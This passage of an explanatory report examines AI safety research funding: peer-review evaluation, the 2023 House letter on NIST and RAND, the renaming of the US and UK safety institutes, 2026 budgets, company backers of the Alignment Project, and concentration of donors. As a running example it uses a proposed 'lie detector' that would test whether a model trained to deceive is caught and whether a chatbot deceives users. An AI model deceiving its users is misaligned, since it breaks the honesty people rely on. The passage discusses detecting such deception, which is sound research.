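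The Alignment Project could provide a better test. Its final panel rejected 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, whose applicants had all been offered the same kind of help from a sponsor. The institute could follow the funded and rejected teams for several years. Funding alone would give the funded teams an advantage, so the fairest comparison would be with rejected teams that found similar funding elsewhere.

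Even a comparison of all 101 projects could detect only a large difference. If half of the 60 funded projects and 30% of the 41 rejected ones produced a useful result, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 percentage points, so the 20-point gap would barely be statistically significant. Funders would learn more by pooling results across several rounds.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses the recommenders' valuations to work out where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, which is not among the published grants, would have received $360,000 from the first $5 million. The fund produced the list to attract other donors, but it could also use it to track the results of organizations that narrowly missed funding,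 as the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute did for the applications it funded with stimulus money.

Deciding what to measure is harder. Studies of peer review in medicine mostly count papers, citations and patents. In AI safety, many citations would come from people who share the reviewers' assumptions, so a popular mistake could look like a success. Nobody can directly observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe. Funders could instead check whether other teams reproduced a result, whether AI developers adopted the method, and whether it still worked on newer systems. For the lie detector, they could give a later version to an independent team and see how often it catches a model the team has trained to deceive.

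## Political and commercial pressure on AI safety funding

Even if a review panel approves the lie detector proposal, the researcher may get no money because a politician objects or a company stops contributing to the fund. Outside pressure can also lead a funder to favor other topics, or to change only the words it uses. AI safety researchers depend on a few government bodies, donors and companies, so losing any one of them can hurt.

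### The House letter about NIST and RAND

In late 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards, was setting up the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The institute would write technical guidance on the risks of AI and fund outside research. On December 14, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about how the agency would choose its grantees.

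Part of their complaint was about procedure. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's Republican chairman, said NIST staff had told the committee in November that they planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, without any apparent competition or public notice. In Politico's report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan identified one group as RAND, a large policy research organization. Vaughan would not confirm this.

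The lawmakers also called the AI safety field's findings "often self-referential" and wrote that researchers rarely revise their work in response to experts' critiques, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that they worried about invalid tests and corporate secrecy. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as research that had not gone through academic peer review.

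RAND replied that the report had passed its usual quality checks, including peer review, according to a later version of the Politico story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). Both statements could be true, because RAND organizes its own reviews, whereas a journal's reviews are organized by an editor with no stake in publishing a particular think tank's report.

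The procedural complaint was the stronger of the two. The lawmakers wanted NIST to hold grantees to the standards of other federal research, but NIH reviewers work under those standards and still disagree about which good applications are best. A competition would at least have let other teams apply and let NIST compare their plans with RAND's.

NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. On December 19 it asked outside experts for advice on testing AI models, but AIPressRoom reported that it was unclear whether the request was a response to the letter. No public record appears to show whether RAND received the award. The lawmakers may have pushed NIST toward a competition, but there is no evidence that RAND lost a grant because of them.

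Other critics soon used the letter in arguments about priorities. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, cited it in *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) to support the view that AI safety methods lack scientific validity. The institute wanted NIST to build methods that also protect people's rights.

RAND faced a more hostile inquiry in September 2024, when Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused it of helping the Biden administration censor Americans (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). In a letter, he gave RAND two weeks to list every federal grant and contract it had received since January 2021 for work on AI or misinformation. He also asked for the names of staff who had advised the government on its AI order.

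Cruz's letter is evidence of political scrutiny but not of a lost award, because he did not ask any agency to withdraw money. It resembles the 2003 list of NIH grants, after which scientists changed their applications even though the NIH stood by the grants. Researchers at RAND may have reacted similarly, but there appears to be no published study of whether they did.

### Changes at the United States institute

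The Trump administration had more direct power over the institute. In February 2025 its cost-cutters were planning to dismiss probationary federal workers, including most of the institute's staff. Fortune (2025) warned that this could end the institute. The institute survived, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

By then NIST had changed the terms for the institute's research partners. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a repost of a Wired report, describes a new agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The agreement also left out tools for tracing the origin of digital content and labeling AI-generated material.

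Dropping the tools from the agreements matters more than dropping the phrases, because a team that had joined to work on those tools could no longer cite them as a shared aim. But these were cooperative research agreements, not grants. Under federal law, an agency's laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and services to such an agreement but can't pay its partners. The new terms therefore changed priorities as well as wording, but no one lost a research award because of them.

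Congress was also trying to influence the institute's priorities. In a May 2025 letter, the leaders of the House China Committee (2025), one from each party, urged the Commerce Department to have the institute do more to understand and predict China's progress in AI. The institute was renamed less than two weeks later, but the timing alone can't show that the letter had any effect. Some lawmakers have since tried to protect the center. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had signed the 2023 letter to NIST, planned a bill to make the center permanent.

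NIST made a similar change in May 2026, when it renamed its AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The group is made up of outside organizations that help NIST develop tests and standards. According to The National (2026), NIST said the new name reflects expanded goals that include innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out the president's AI plan.

The consortium's work may have changed less than the missing word suggests. NIST says much of the earlier work will continue, and FedScoop lists risks and impacts among the subjects of the consortium's six task groups. In its announcement, NIST said it was restarting a group on chemical and biological security. But existing members have to sign an amendment accepting the changes, so they can't ignore the new aims. Here too, members join through cooperative agreements, which don't bring them federal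 money.

### Federal research money in 2026

Spending laws are a better guide to research funding than a center's name. The 2026 spending bill directed $55 million to NIST's work on AI, with $10 million for the renamed center and $45 million for AI research programs, according to *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026). Granted AI, the commercial site that published the article, put NIST's total research budget at $1.249 billion, 44% more than the White House had requested. That implies a request of about $867 million, so Congress rejected a deep cut.

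These figures don't show how much AI safety researchers outside the government will receive. NIST can spend the $45 million on its own staff or on AI research that has little to do with preventing serious harm. The same site reported a $20 million joint effort between NIST and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, but this partnership is not an open competition for funding.

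Under the 2025 executive order, AI safety researchers seeking NSF grants face the same political approval as everyone else, and they are subject to the same agency delays. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as the only witness for a July hearing on the 2027 budget. According to Scientific American, when lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he didn't know the details and that the NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

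House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to Dir. Kratsios on OSTP Initiative* (2026) accuses Kratsios of absorbing hundreds of millions of dollars meant for the NSF into projects of the White House science office, which he runs. The accusation comes from political opponents. Even if it is true, it wouldn't show that officials had singled out AI safety, because it concerns the NSF's money in general. The end of the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program isn't evidence of that either, since its last deadline came before the change of administration.

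### The renamed United Kingdom institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation UK AISI. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The UK AI Security Institute continued its research grants after the change. On March 5, weeks later, it opened its Challenge Fund, with £50,000 to £200,000 for each project, and it still described the subject as "AI safety and security". It also kept 20 projects from an earlier program on how AI could disrupt important services such as hospitals and power grids. The much larger Alignment Project followed in July, starting with £15 million and awarding more than £27 million in its first round.

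The new focus may still have changed who applied. A researcher studying whether hiring software treats women unfairly had less reason to apply to the institute than before, while the lie detector fitted its priorities well. Elected ministers are entitled to choose between those subjects. The grant record contains no evidence that ministers overruled reviewers on an individual award, or that another government pressed them to change the name.

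### Companies behind the Alignment Project

UK AISI lists 16 backers of the Alignment Project, including government bodies, charities, and four companies that develop AI systems or sell the computing power to run them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. These companies have an interest in what the grantees find. If the lie detector showed that a popular chatbot often deceives its users, the public would benefit from knowing, but the result would embarrass the company that made the chatbot.

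OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. At the average grant size of about £450,000, that would pay for 12 of the 60 projects. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support. The company's claim that it does not influence selection is plausible for the first round, since experts had reviewed the proposals by the time OpenAI announced its grant. But that claim does not cover Anthropic and Amazon, which had backed the fund since its launch.

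The published rules give partners some part in selection. According to the UK AI Security Institute, partners score applications by their own criteria and can remove applicants who fail their legal and financial checks. A partner can also reserve its money for a particular purpose. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, offered up to $1 million for research in Canada. Readers can easily judge an open restriction like this, but they can't tell from the rules whether any company scored proposals, or whether a low score from one company could block a project that the other partners liked.

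The rules include a separate final panel and conflict-of-interest checks. They also let grantees own what they invent, although the project receives a license to use it and to pass that right on to others. The protection for publishing results is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute decides on publication restrictions case by case, depending on the funder, and advises applicants to settle any requirements with the funder before releasing results. The lie detector researcher would be wise to get written permission to publish unfavorable findings before she accepts the grant.

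A company could have more influence over the choice of topics than over individual awards. The fund's expert advisers guide its research focus, and one of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. His expertise is a good reason to consult him, and there is no sign that he favored OpenAI. The fund could still disclose how advisers with company ties handle topics that affect those companies.

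Companies also control resources that researchers can't buy with a grant. OpenAI acknowledges that some alignment research requires access to its most advanced models and a great deal of computing power, which independent researchers often lack. Amazon offered the fund's grantees up to £5 million in computing credits. A company that refused access to a model could stop a study that every reviewer had approved, and the refusal would not appear in any record of grant decisions.

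Industry has a larger role in the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and charities set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports that the fund chose a group of projects from over 100 proposals after "a rigorous review process". Several test whether AI agents could help carry out cyberattacks or other large-scale harm. The results could displease the companies, which counts against the suspicion that they fund only flattering research. It would be stronger evidence if the fund supported work that argues for slowing the companies down.

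Company money clearly increased the number of awards at both funds. There is no public evidence that a company blocked an award, but few people outside the funds would be able to tell.

### A field with few donors

The dispute over RAND was partly about its other funders. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Politico linked him and RAND's president to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources.

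Many AI and biosecurity researchers told Politico that the movement exaggerates the risk of catastrophe and has little evidence for it. They suspected its ties to leading AI companies served to hold back smaller competitors or distract regulators from harm that AI already causes. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, wrote of "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language".

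Suspicions about funders' motives are hard to test, but concentrated funding is a worry even if those motives are good. Suppose a good but unfashionable proposal has a 30% chance with each of three funders. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three rely on the same few advisers and always agree, the chance is only 30%. Honest donors can therefore leave a gap in a field by trusting the same people. Applicants who know this may stop proposing unfashionable ideas, just as scientists avoid subjects that politicians attack.

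Donors can reply that they fund work others neglect. Coefficient Giving has long treated neglect by other funders as a reason to enter a subject. The NSF apparently didn't renew the safe learning program that Coefficient Giving helped fund, which supports the donors' claim that public agencies would have done less without them. Critics can also cite the program as an example of a private donor helping to decide what a public agency studies.

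The reply is a good answer to people who want these donors to leave the field, but a weaker one to the worry about shared mistakes, because donors who support neglected work can still all neglect the same part of it. The critics' subjects may need private money more now that the British institute has turned away from bias and the American one has dropped fairness from its partner agreements. Foundations that care about those harms could fund research on them without taking money from research on catastrophes.

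### Who can stop a grant

Researchers who want to avoid political interference might prefer private money, but they would give up some ways of finding out how funding decisions were made and challenging them.

| Source of money | Who can refuse or stop a grant | What outsiders can learn | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States agency | Career officials and political appointees | Awards are public, but the reasons may come out only through lawsuits or records requests | Her university can sue, though it may need two courts to recover the money |
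| UK Alignment Project | The selection board beforehand, and the funders later if the team can't finish | Criteria and winners are public, but individual reviews are not | Revise and reapply, or ask a court to review whether a public body acted lawfully |
| Philanthropic donor | Staff, trustees or the donor | Many publish their grants, but few explain refusals | Usually only apply elsewhere, unless a contract protects her |
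| AI company | Its managers | Mostly what the company chooses to publish | Usually only apply elsewhere, unless a contract protects her |

Public funding is the most exposed to political pressure, as the NSF terminations showed, but it is also the easiest for outsiders to trace. They learned about the NSF's messages because the law gave them a right to request information. A private donor who drops a project after a call from a senator, or a company that drops one because it threatens a product, may never have to disclose the reason.

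Having several funders protects a project only if one can replace another. If two funders each pay half the budget and each has an independent 10% chance of withdrawing, a project that needs the full budget has a 19% chance of stopping (1 − 0.9²). If either funder could cover the whole cost, the chance would be 1%. A shared fund such as the Alignment Project could come closer to the second case by collecting each company's full contribution before it chooses projects. A company that disliked the lie detector's results could still refuse to pay into the next round, but it couldn't take back the money for this one.
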